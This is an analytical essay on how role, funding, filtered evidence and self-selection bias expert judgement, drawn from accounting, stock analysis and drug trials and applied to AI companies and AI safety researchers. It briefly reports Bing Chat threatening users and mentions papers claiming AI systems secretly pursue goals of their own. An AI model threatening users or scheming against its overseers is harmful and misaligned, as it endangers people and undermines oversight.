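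To test whether advisers' judgements were sincere, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public through newspapers and campus flyers. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a company, each advised by an agent. After giving their public advice, the agents wrote down a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents estimated that their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, although their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

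Part of this could be anchoring, because each agent had already seen the client's own figure, but the difference between the two sides remained when Moore and colleagues accounted for that. Insincerity is again a poor explanation, which leaves motivated reasoning or Spamann's role-induced version of it.

Surprisingly, the way agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped that a grateful client would reward them with further business. Agents on the flat fee had nothing to gain from partisanship and $3 to gain from accuracy, but they were still partisan. In a third experiment, where every agent received the flat fee, getting to know the client first made no significant difference either.

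Money may still distort judgement. The second experiment had only about nine agents in each of its six conditions, 56 in all, so Moore and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay, and a few dollars are a poor stand-in for a partner's income. But simply working for someone seems to cause much of the bias that people usually blame on money.

Moore and Loewenstein (2004) argue in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* that self-interest influences people automatically, before they notice it, while professional duty takes deliberate effort. Small concessions then become habits. Arthur Andersen himself once told a client that was inflating its profits that he wouldn't approve the accounts for all the money in Chicago. Decades later, shortly before the energy company Enron collapsed, his firm was preparing to advertise a new style of auditing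 with Enron as its example. The theory fits this history well, but one firm's decline is not much of a test of it.

### Analysts who recommended their own banks' clients

Investment banks earn fees by selling a company's shares to the public for the first time, and their analysts then tell investors whether to buy those shares. In the 1990s, an analyst who helped win such business could earn two to four times the bonus of one who didn't. A Morgan Stanley memo reported by the Wall Street Journal in 1992 described a policy under which "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

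In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Michaely and Womack tested whether managing a company's flotation affected a bank's advice on its shares. They studied 391 companies that floated in 1990 and 1991. American rules kept the banks silent for the first 25 days after each flotation. In the month after that, analysts at the bank that had led the sale issued 50 per cent more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. They tended to recommend shares that had been falling, while the other analysts recommended shares that had been rising. Two years after flotation, the average return on shares recommended by their own bank was more than 50 percentage points lower than on shares recommended by other analysts. Michaely and Womack measured these returns from the day of flotation, so some of the gap had opened before anyone made a recommendation,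 but the shares recommended by their own bank also did worse afterwards.

Better information does not explain why analysts were more enthusiastic about their own banks' clients. A bank that has spent months examining a company should know more about it than its rivals do, so its analysts' recommendations should have done better than the rivals', but they did worse. A few incompetent banks do not explain the result either, because the non-clients did better at 12 of the 14 brokers that recommended both clients and non-clients. If being a client made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

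Some of the analysts were certainly insincere, since Moore and Loewenstein mention analysts who sold shares that they were telling investors to buy, and e-mails in which they were frank about it. Others may have convinced themselves that their ratings were right. The whole pattern could also result from how companies choose banks. In surveys on that choice, about three-quarters of executives said that the quality of a bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst were key factors. Suppose that five analysts honestly disagree about a new company, and the company hires the bank whose analyst likes it most. That analyst is probably too enthusiastic. If every company chose this way, banks would overrate their own clients without any analyst having changed his mind, and the comparison across 14 brokers would look the same.

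### The funding effect in medicine

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored research to favour the sponsor more often than other research does. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing studies paid for by drug and medical device makers with studies paid for by others. The sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often and drew favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of independent studies found a product effective, for example, about 64 per cent of sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues later published the review in a journal, but their searches still ended in 2015, so the figures don't cover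 more recent trials.

None of the standard flaws in method explained the difference. The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as carefully as the others did, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results, which suggests that somebody, sincerely or not, was interpreting those results favourably. That finding rests on only six papers.

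The ratio of 1.27 doesn't by itself prove bias, because companies have good commercial reasons to test the drugs most likely to work and can choose a weak drug for comparison. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided both problems by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs under different sponsors. All the trials were randomised, double-blind tests of antidepressants and antipsychotics. According to Drug Discovery News, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer had sponsored the trial.

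ScienceBlog describes one of these pairs, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor and its rival Prozac, which Wyeth compared over 15 years. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three with other funding. With only three trials in the second group, chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in eight, so the example illustrates the finding but adds little evidence for it.

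Oostrom found that publication bias played an important part in the difference, which the recorded features of the trials did not explain. Filtering is therefore the best-supported route by which financial stakes skew medical evidence. Even a trial that is honest in every detail can mislead if its sponsor has left others unpublished.

### Which remedies worked

Babcock and colleagues had first tried the easiest remedy, telling their plaintiffs and defendants about the bias, but it failed. The participants expected their opponents to be biased and considered themselves immune. In the 1997 experiment, the researchers instead asked half of the students to list the weaknesses of their own case. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4. Only 49 pairs took part, so the exact figures are uncertain,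 but Babcock and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which considering the opposite also reduced other biases.

Most professions rely on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they had seen briefly from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely suggested an estimate to each of them. Some advisers earned more when the person's estimate was too high, and those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't. The people they advised discounted the suggestions too little, and ended up worse off than if they had not been told about the incentive. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or they may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

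The investors Michaely and Womack studied had a similar problem. Anyone could find out which bank had sold a company's shares. On the day of a recommendation, the share price rose by 2.7 per cent if the recommendation came from that bank and by 4.4 per cent if it came from another, so investors knew to discount the advice. Judging by how the shares performed afterwards, they discounted it too little. Readers can learn from a disclosure that a bias is possible, but they also need to know how large it is.

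Later work is more favourable to disclosure. Part of Cain's dissertation on its shortcomings concerns which organisational settings make them better or worse. One such condition is whether advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down a conflict of interest. Many did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it, and their advice improved. Disclosure helped by making the conflict embarrassing to accept, so it doesn't help people who can't do their job without the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2015) also found that advisers gave more biased advice when they knew the client could get a second opinion.

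Trial registration helps expose filtering because researchers announce a trial and its main outcome before it starts, so readers can see if a result is missing or altered. Oostrom concludes that registration may be effective against the sponsorship bias. In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 had found a significant benefit, but only 2 of 25 did after registration became standard. Other things changed in those years too, and perhaps the easy discoveries had run out. Even with registration, researchers can still draw overly favorable conclusions from results that everyone can see.

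Separating analysts from bankers partly worked. In 2003 American regulators reached a settlement with ten large banks that cut the link between analysts' pay and their banks' deals. Two more banks joined the next year. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues found in 2009 that analysts with ties to a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to recommend it. But they were still reluctant to criticise it, and recommendations as a whole had become less informative.

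The evidence for bans on holdings is thinner. Even in Enron's day, auditors could not own shares in the companies they audited, but those companies still paid their fees. The closest thing to an experiment is the group of agents paid a flat $9, who favoured their side even though they had no financial stake. A ban removes one motive but leaves the influence of employer, colleagues and role. It may still be worth having, if only because it makes outright insincerity less profitable.

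Professionals are also poor judges of which conflict-of-interest rules they need. Carnegie Mellon University reported that Loewenstein's team found doctors biased about such rules for their own profession, and financial planners even more biased about rules for theirs.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI companies share much of this setting. Moore and colleagues chose cases that the accounting rules left open, and deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release leaves at least as much room for judgement. Staff at these companies belong to one side for years, whether or not they keep their shares. Their employer can also decide which results to share outside the company. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the position of technology companies to a world in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil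 fuels affect the climate.

A company could copy registration fairly easily by publishing the design of a safety test, and the result that would count as a failure, before running it. The main association for research on language processing, the field behind chatbots, does not even require authors to state their conflicts of interest, as Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) point out in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*.

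The sizes of these effects can't be applied to AI staff. No experiment has given participants $44 million in shares, and the agents' valuations can't be used to estimate how bias grows with the sum, because the agents' pay made no measurable difference. AI staff are also more like the enthusiastic underwriter than the student with a coin toss, since many took the job because of what they already believed.

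The greatest difference is that judgements in the other professions could be checked against an answer. The students had a judge's award, the agents had a panel's valuation, and the analysts had two years of share prices. Even the drug trials compared the same pairs of drugs on standard measures. There is no such figure for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so researchers can't measure an expert's error. At best they can do what Spamann did and show that two groups differ by more than they should.

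It is therefore still possible in AI that insiders are more optimistic because they know more, an explanation that Michaely and Womack ruled out for the banks' analysts. If the staff of a frontier AI company rate their next model as safer than outsiders do, they may be biased, or they may have seen test results that outsiders have not. The analysts could have made the same defence in 1991, and it took two years of returns to refute it.

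## Filtered evidence: seeing only part of what there is

If a company's staff have seen test results that outsiders have not, someone at the company chose which results to release, so outsiders have only filtered evidence. The staff's evidence is also filtered, through their colleagues. Filtered evidence misleads people who are wrong about how it reached them, even if they weigh it fairly.

### Five passes

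Suppose a safe AI system passes a certain test 80 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 50 per cent of the time. A colleague mentions that a new system has passed five times. Each pass is 1.6 times as probable if the system is safe (0.8/0.5), so five independent passes have a likelihood ratio of 1.6⁵, or about 10.5. A listener who started at even odds should now be about 91 per cent sure that the system is safe.

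Now suppose that the colleague ran the test ten times and mentions only the five passes. The other five runs were failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. All ten results together have a ratio of 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or 0.107, which puts the probability of safety at about 10 per cent. The listener, having heard only about the passes, puts it at about 91 per cent, even though the colleague said nothing false and the listener made no arithmetical mistake.

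| Tests run | Failures left out | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 91% |
| 6 | 1 | 81% |
| 7 | 2 | 63% |
| 8 | 3 | 40% |
| 9 | 4 | 21% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% |

One failure cancels almost exactly two passes (1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 1.02), so leaving out three is enough to reverse the conclusion.

A listener who doesn't know how many tests there were can still work out how confident to be. Suppose five and ten tests seem equally likely. A safe system would pass five tests out of five 33 per cent of the time, and exactly five out of ten 3 per cent of the time. For an unsafe system, the figures are 3 per cent and 25 per cent. Averaging the two cases gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, so the listener should be 56 per cent sure that the system is safe. Merely suspecting a filter removes most of the good news's value as evidence, and the listener can recover it only by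 asking how many tests the colleague ran.

### The rule behind a report

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, argued that when someone mentions a fact, the listener learns both the fact and that the speaker, following some rule, chose to mention it. The essay illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which has money behind it, and the host opens the second door to reveal an empty room. Whether the contestant should switch to the third door depends on the rule the host follows. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch, because the third door has the money two times in three. If the host always opens the second door, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely to have the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already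 picked the one with the money, switching is a mistake.

Yudkowsky also imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. *The Bottom Line*, the previous essay in the series, concluded that the arguer's verdict is evidence only of which box's owner paid more. The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replied that this goes too far, because it is usually harder to make a convincing case for something false. In a comment on the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's confidence should rise with each sign of a diamond the arguer presents, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows there are no more signs to come.

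Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing from two opposing sides. Each side has a motive to present whatever the other leaves out, so the judge should get all the evidence. According to *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, this works nearly as well as one honest inquirer when there are two possible answers, but less well when there are many. The public argument about AI has this weakness, because when AI companies debate safety organisations, neither has much reason to present evidence that AI will turn out to be a modest technology.

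The essay also warns against dismissing an argument just because it was filtered, since that excuse could be used to dismiss anything. People who have followed a dispute for years probably already know their own side's best arguments, so they have no reason to suppose there are others that would cancel out an awkward fact. Newcomers who have heard only one side have much more reason to be wary.

### Whether people allow for what is missing

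Many people don't account for the evidence they aren't shown, even when they know exactly how it was filtered. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment at the University of Bonn in which a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants earned money for estimating the average. They saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only when it had fewer than three to show. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before they could start.

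In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, and could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100. Numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. These participants' average answer was 119, while a control group, whose screens also showed the missing numbers as 70s, gave an average answer of 110. Over all eight rounds, the filter moved answers about halfway from the correct estimate to the average of the visible numbers.

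But few people were halfway. About half of the participants followed a consistent rule, and 87 per cent of those either corrected for the filter completely or ignored the missing numbers completely. To test whether the correction was too difficult, Enke ran a version in which the computer withheld numbers at random, so that participants only had to assume that the missing ones were average. They neglected the missing numbers about as much as before. But a short on-screen reminder about the numbers they couldn't see cut the neglect by roughly half, which suggests that many participants had never thought about them.

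Participants did not improve over six rounds of practice, even though they learned the right answer each time. Harder arithmetic made the neglect worse, even though correcting for the filter was no harder. This suggests that people reading a long technical document about an AI model may be so occupied with understanding it that they don't consider what it leaves out.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people could learn from other investors' results. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Skilled investors avoid bad projects, so their results make projects in general look better than they are.

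### What AI companies publish

Research from an AI company passes through a filter of this kind before outsiders read it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. Comments from outside the research team were mostly about how the work would look, and rarely about whether it was right. A former researcher described a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of its downsides. The review also affected which projects people were willing to start, since few researchers want to spend months on something they can't publish, and leaks or disclosure laws can't reveal the results of work that was never done.

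Similar complaints go back some years. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, saw a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work about the risks of highly capable AI. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that the economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that its economic research team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

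In April 2026, Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's lobbying, had stopped or sidelined studies on five subjects, including the environmental effects of AI and the way ChatGPT steers users' career decisions. Lehane told Sun that the company wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Saunders concedes in *What OpenAI Stopped Studying* that one of the five studies, on long-run economic forecasting, may have been premature, and that nobody outside the company knows what any of them would have found. But Sun's sources also described a policy of keeping quiet about a problem until OpenAI had a solution to it. Such a policy would skew the record, as unpublished drug trials do.

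Saunders contrasts this with Anthropic, which has published research on users who regretted letting its model Claude make personal decisions for them. It also published an experiment in which junior engineers who used its coding tool finished tasks only a little faster and understood their work less. A company would rather not have findings like these, so they deserve a good deal of trust. Anthropic may still be holding other findings back, and Saunders points out that its brand depends partly on publishing unfavorable results.

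Trade secrecy filters evidence in a different way. The Financial Times revealed in April 2025 that Google DeepMind's rules impose a six-month wait before "strategic" papers on generative AI are released, and that researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should come out at all (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back work in which Google's models did worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Both omissions make existing AI models look better than they are, although the second also helped a rival.

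Outside testers could show the public evidence that a company would leave out, if they can publish what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside evaluators publish, because they worried about trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, but a company that can veto an evaluator's findings is again choosing what the public sees.

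In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of its cause, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They also describe how evidence can be filtered without anyone withholding it. Some harms are easy to test for in a laboratory, such as whether a model will insult a group of people, but most effects on society are not. A government that waits for solid evidence will therefore hear mainly about the harms that are easy to measure.

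### The silence of former staff

Former employees could fill some of these gaps, but OpenAI gave them a strong reason not to. From at least 2019, its exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company or revealing that they had agreed to this. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and his account helped the news site Vox expose the terms in May 2024. OpenAI then released most former staff from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would not do so.

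The secrecy about the promise mattered as much as the promise itself. Suppose ten people leave a careless company unhappy, and each has a 50 per cent chance of criticising it publicly. The chance that all ten stay silent is about one in a thousand, so their silence would be strong evidence that the company is careful. If a threat to their shares lowers each person's chance of speaking to 5 per cent, all ten stay silent 60 per cent of the time, and their silence is very weak evidence. An outsider who didn't know about the threat would still find the silence very reassuring. Withdrawing the terms made the silence of former staff more informative, although they still had ordinary duties of confidentiality.

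### Colleagues, and people who can't be bothered to argue

Ordinary conversation filters evidence too. Enke points out that no newspaper runs a headline about a day without a terrorist attack, and people don't usually tell their friends about an experiment that produced nothing interesting. The effect is stronger when everyone has the same friends. Transformer reports that most AI safety researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners in their own office or at a frontier AI company. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in mainstream venues. One common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. People in that position hear the objections their colleagues find interesting, and the choice of who enters the field narrows the range of those objections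 further.

Other objections are missing because nobody had a good reason to work them out. People who believe that AI may kill everyone have an overwhelming reason to spend their careers saying so, raising money and preparing replies to critics, while people who find the argument unconvincing generally work on something else. One sceptic about AI catastrophe has called this difference a motivation gap. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on the arrival of very powerful AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. A newcomer who looks for the opposing case will find far fewer professionals making it, and many of the amateurs wrote out of anger or amusement.

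So the polish of each side's case is a poor guide to which side is right. If well-funded advocates produce a weak argument, there was probably no better one to find, as when Yudkowsky's salesman runs out of signs, but a weak argument from someone writing at weekends may only reflect a lack of time. The neglected side isn't necessarily correct, though. The people who warned that the gases in refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer cared far more than those who doubted it, and they were right. Salaries also can't account for the whole gap, because people warned about AI for years when doing so brought them little money and some ridicule.

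Doubters can also find sponsors once someone's profits are at risk, as they did over climate change. Leading the Future now uses campaign money to pay people to argue against strict AI rules. But they argue mostly about regulation, and someone could accept all their arguments and still think the danger from AI is large.

### Counting one source several times

People can also overcount the evidence that gets through a filter, because they hear it repeated. Suppose an experiment's result supports a hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of 3, and four colleagues each mention the result without saying where they heard it. A listener who started at even odds should be 75 per cent sure of the hypothesis. A listener who treats the colleagues as four independent witnesses will multiply the odds by 3 four times and end up 99 per cent sure.

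This mistake is easy to make with news about AI companies. eWeek, beSpacific and Gizmodo all carried the story about OpenAI's economists, but they all got it from Wired, which relied on four anonymous sources. Similarly, Sherwood News, Slashdot and Fortune (2026) all repeated a single Financial Times report about DeepMind. Sun's investigation of OpenAI was separate from Wired's, so it adds some evidence. But the people who told Sun about the abandoned studies were also anonymous, so readers can't rule out that some of them had talked to Wired too.

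Scientific papers can overlap less obviously, by sharing assumptions. According to a critique cited by Transformer, a small set of overlapping authors from one close community wrote most of the papers that claim to find "scheming", in which AI systems secretly work towards goals of their own. Ten such papers may report ten real experiments, but if they share a wrong assumption, all ten could be wrong.

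Agreement can be misleading even when everyone reasons well. Suppose people take turns to say whether a system is safe. Each starts at even odds and has a private clue that is right two times in three, and anyone whose evidence is balanced goes by their own clue. The first two people say "safe". The third person's clue points to "unsafe", but two clues against one make the system twice as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the third person also says "safe". Everyone afterwards does the same, whatever their own clue. Economists call this an information cascade. When a hundred people have agreed, an observer has learned only the first two clues, which justify 80 per cent confidence that the system is safe. If all hundred had announced their clues instead of their conclusions, the group could have been nearly certain of the answer, and it might have discovered that the first two clues were wrong.

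AI researchers are in much the same position when they learn what their most respected colleagues expect before making their own forecasts. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the researchers' agreement arose this way, because people seldom say what they thought before they heard everyone else.

### What outsiders can't see

Much of the evidence that companies withhold would make their products look worse, but some would make AI look more powerful. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to the 2017 design that today's language models are based on. If a company made another advance of that size, people who follow AI through published papers might learn of it late.

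Insiders' fears may also rest on unpublished evidence. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that staff at both companies were alarmed by models they considered too powerful ever to release. More than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Outsiders have never used these models, so if they attribute the alarm to office mood or marketing, they may be ignoring the only sign they have of evidence the companies have not published.

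Mills's sources were also a filtered sample, since frightened employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. The two companies together employ roughly 9,300 people. If only 1 per cent of them were alarmed, that would be 93 people, more than enough to supply two dozen sources, so the number of sources is weak evidence of what most of the staff believe. But a few well-placed employees could be right about a dangerous model that most of their colleagues had never worked with. Outsiders would learn more from the test results that frightened those few than from a poll of the whole staff.

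## Who becomes an expert: selection by belief and by funding

People become experts in a subject after deciding that it is worth years of their time. In AI, that decision depends partly on the same beliefs that governments and journalists later ask experts about. For example, a poll of everyone at a frontier AI company would reach only people who chose to work there, and few of them probably applied thinking that AI was a passing fad. Funders also choose which experts have the money to continue their work. These selection effects can slant a field even if all its members reason honestly and well.

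### Why people who expect AI soon become AI researchers

A person's AI timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on traits they had beforehand, such as general optimism about technology. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field. Experts will therefore tend to forecast earlier dates than randomly chosen people would after the same training, according to *Selection bias from optimistic experts* by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI timelines. "Optimistic" in the title means expecting AI soon, whether or not it turns out well.

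The selection argument applies twice to people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can, because they first chose AI and then chose its most ambitious branch. In the MIRI dataset, a collection of predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher in other branches. Those other researchers expected it earlier than people outside the field did, perhaps by several decades, but AI Impacts considers that comparison less clear. The samples were tiny, with 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. All of them were made before ChatGPT, at a time when AGI was a minority interest and not yet the declared aim of the largest AI companies.

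AI Impacts admits that expertise could explain the gap. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, and wishful thinking would produce the same pattern. AI Impacts therefore treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the selection effect. That limit assumes that studying AI doesn't make people expect AGI later. If it does, the selection effect could be larger than the gap, because learning would offset part of it.

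This matters because the public hears mostly from the selected groups. About 80 per cent of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those were of AGI researchers in particular.

### A model of who enters

Suppose that people's first guesses about how long human-level AI will take follow a bell curve, with an average of 40 years and a standard deviation of 20, and that only people who guess less than 30 years go into AI. The cut-off is half a standard deviation below the average, so 31 per cent of people enter. The average guess among them is

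average − standard deviation × (height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off / share of people below it)

which is 40 − 20 × (0.352 / 0.309), or about 17 years. For the people who stay out, the same calculation gives 40 + 20 × (0.352 / 0.691), or about 50 years. A newspaper that surveyed both groups would report that experts expect AI 33 years sooner than the public, although the new experts have not yet learned anything and nobody has reasoned badly. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. If only people who guessed less than 20 years went into AI, entrants would average between 9 and 10 years.

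But the entrants may be closer to the truth. If AI is 20 years away, their average is off by 3 years and the outsiders' by 30. The entrants' average first guess is closer whenever the true figure is below about 34 years, the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

Entrants also go on to study the subject. The table is based on the assumption that fair evidence moves them two-thirds of the way from their first guess to the truth, while outsiders learn nothing.

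| True time until AI | Entrants' error at first | Entrants' error after study | Outsiders' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 2 years | 1 year | 35 years |
| 30 years | 13 years | 4 years | 20 years |
| 40 years | 23 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| 60 years | 43 years | 14 years | 10 years |

In the third row, the truth equals the whole population's average guess, so selection only makes entrants less accurate. Even there, entrants become more accurate than outsiders once study has moved their guesses a little more than halfway to the truth. When AI is 60 years away, entrants remain further from the truth than outsiders.

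The gap between experts' and the public's forecasts doesn't show which group to believe. It would help to know what the experts thought before they became experts. If selection explains their early dates, students entering AI should already give early dates when their course begins, whereas if expertise explains them, the students' dates should become earlier during the course. AI Impacts also points out that selection bias affects only forecasts that rest on personal judgement. When a forecaster extends a published trend by a stated method, a sceptic can repeat the calculation, so it doesn't matter what sort of person did it first.

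### Safety researchers and professional doubters

People usually become safety researchers only if they believe that powerful AI is coming fairly soon and that it could do great harm. Someone who expects it in 200 years has little reason to start work now, even if the prospect frightens them.

Suppose half of a population thinks powerful AI is near, half thinks it would be dangerous, and the two opinions are unrelated. People who think it is near and dangerous go into AI safety, people who think it is near and harmless join AI companies, and everyone else works in other fields. A survey of the two professions would find complete agreement that AI is near, even though only half the population thinks so. Real careers don't sort people this neatly, and many company staff think AI is dangerous. But this kind of selection is a second reason to discount agreement between AI companies and their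 safety critics about timelines, and it would apply even if neither group had money at stake.

Selection also happens when people leave a field. A safety researcher who decides that the danger is slight has a good reason to change jobs, and those who do will be missing from the next survey of safety researchers. Similarly, someone who makes a living by exposing AI hype probably suspected hype before they started, and would find it hard to continue the work if they changed their mind.

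None of this means safety researchers are wrong. Most virologists presumably thought viruses mattered before they studied any. But virologists get lab results every week that can correct a mistaken first impression, while safety researchers may wait decades to learn whether theirs was right.

### Which predictions reach the public

Even among people with the same job, those who expect AI soon have more reason to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests several causes. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years is more worried, or more excited, than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer the more alarming book. People also tend to announce opinions they think others don't share, which favours very late dates as well as very early ones.

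Another cause is that a prediction that AI won't arrive by a given date is easy to overlook. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and anyone collecting predictions will record their dates. The rest will probably describe 2050 without AI and give no date to record. The ten writers' dates average 2050, but the recorded dates average 2025.

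People who compile forecasts have made cruder versions of this mistake. In an early version of the MIRI dataset, several estimates of 70 years came from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers recorded the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other two, so the figure came mostly from the wording of the question.

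Surveys should suffer less from these biases, because people usually agree to answer a long questionnaire before they see the question about AI timelines. AI Impacts found that surveys gave later median dates than public statements did, and very roughly estimated the difference at less than a decade. A 1973 poll by the British AI researcher Donald Michie fits this pattern. He asked 63 experts when AI would match an adult human, and only 17 chose 20 years or less, while 26 chose more than 50. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, contrasts these answers with the earlier dates that experts had volunteered in print, but says that a single poll proves little.

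Publication bias therefore seems to be a smaller problem than self-selection into the field. A reader can avoid most publication bias by preferring surveys to books, but even a perfect survey of AI researchers would cover only people who chose to work on AI.

### How a sponsor can shift a field without corrupting anyone

Once people have entered a field, money affects whose work becomes influential. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a disaster in heart medicine. In 1979 the Harvard professor Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs could be life-threatening. His group judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, judged them by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, which took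 days or weeks.

Drug companies preferred to work with Morganroth and Winkle. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. By the mid-1980s, researchers with no company funding were also judging the drugs by their effect on heartbeats. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

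Selection can explain this without motivated reasoning. The companies picked Morganroth because of methods Morganroth already recommended. Morganroth recommended the same methods after working with them, and could truthfully have said that the money had changed nothing.

Someone might still suspect that funding influenced the researchers unconsciously. To rule this out, Holman and Bruner built a computer model of researchers whom money cannot influence:

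1. Twenty researchers compare two treatments. One works 50 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent, but nobody knows which is better. (In the heart case, the better "treatment" was to give no drug.)
2. Researchers measure success in different ways, so the same treatment appears to work more often for some of them than for others. A few methods make the worse treatment look better.
3. In each round, every researcher tries whichever treatment they currently think is better. At the outset some can afford 50 trials a round and others up to 100. They all update their beliefs correctly on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
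4. Now and then a researcher leaves, with a 2 per cent chance in each round. A newcomer adopts the method of someone already in the field, and researchers who run more trials are proportionally more likely to be the one copied.
5. A sponsor pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method flatters the worse treatment by more than a set margin, such as 3 percentage points.

With the sponsor's money, the favoured researchers produce more of the evidence that everyone else learns from and train more of the next generation. Suppose ten laboratories each run 75 trials a round, and two of the laboratories use a method that suits the sponsor. If a newcomer's chance of learning a method equals its share of the trials, the chance of learning this one is 20 per cent. If the sponsor pays each of the two laboratories to run another 100 trials, they run 350 of the field's 950 trials, and the chance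 rises to 37 per cent.

Holman and Bruner found that even modest funding made the researchers noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment, and that more funding reduced the likelihood further. The sponsor did not have this effect when all the researchers used the same method, because it could not then favour some over others.

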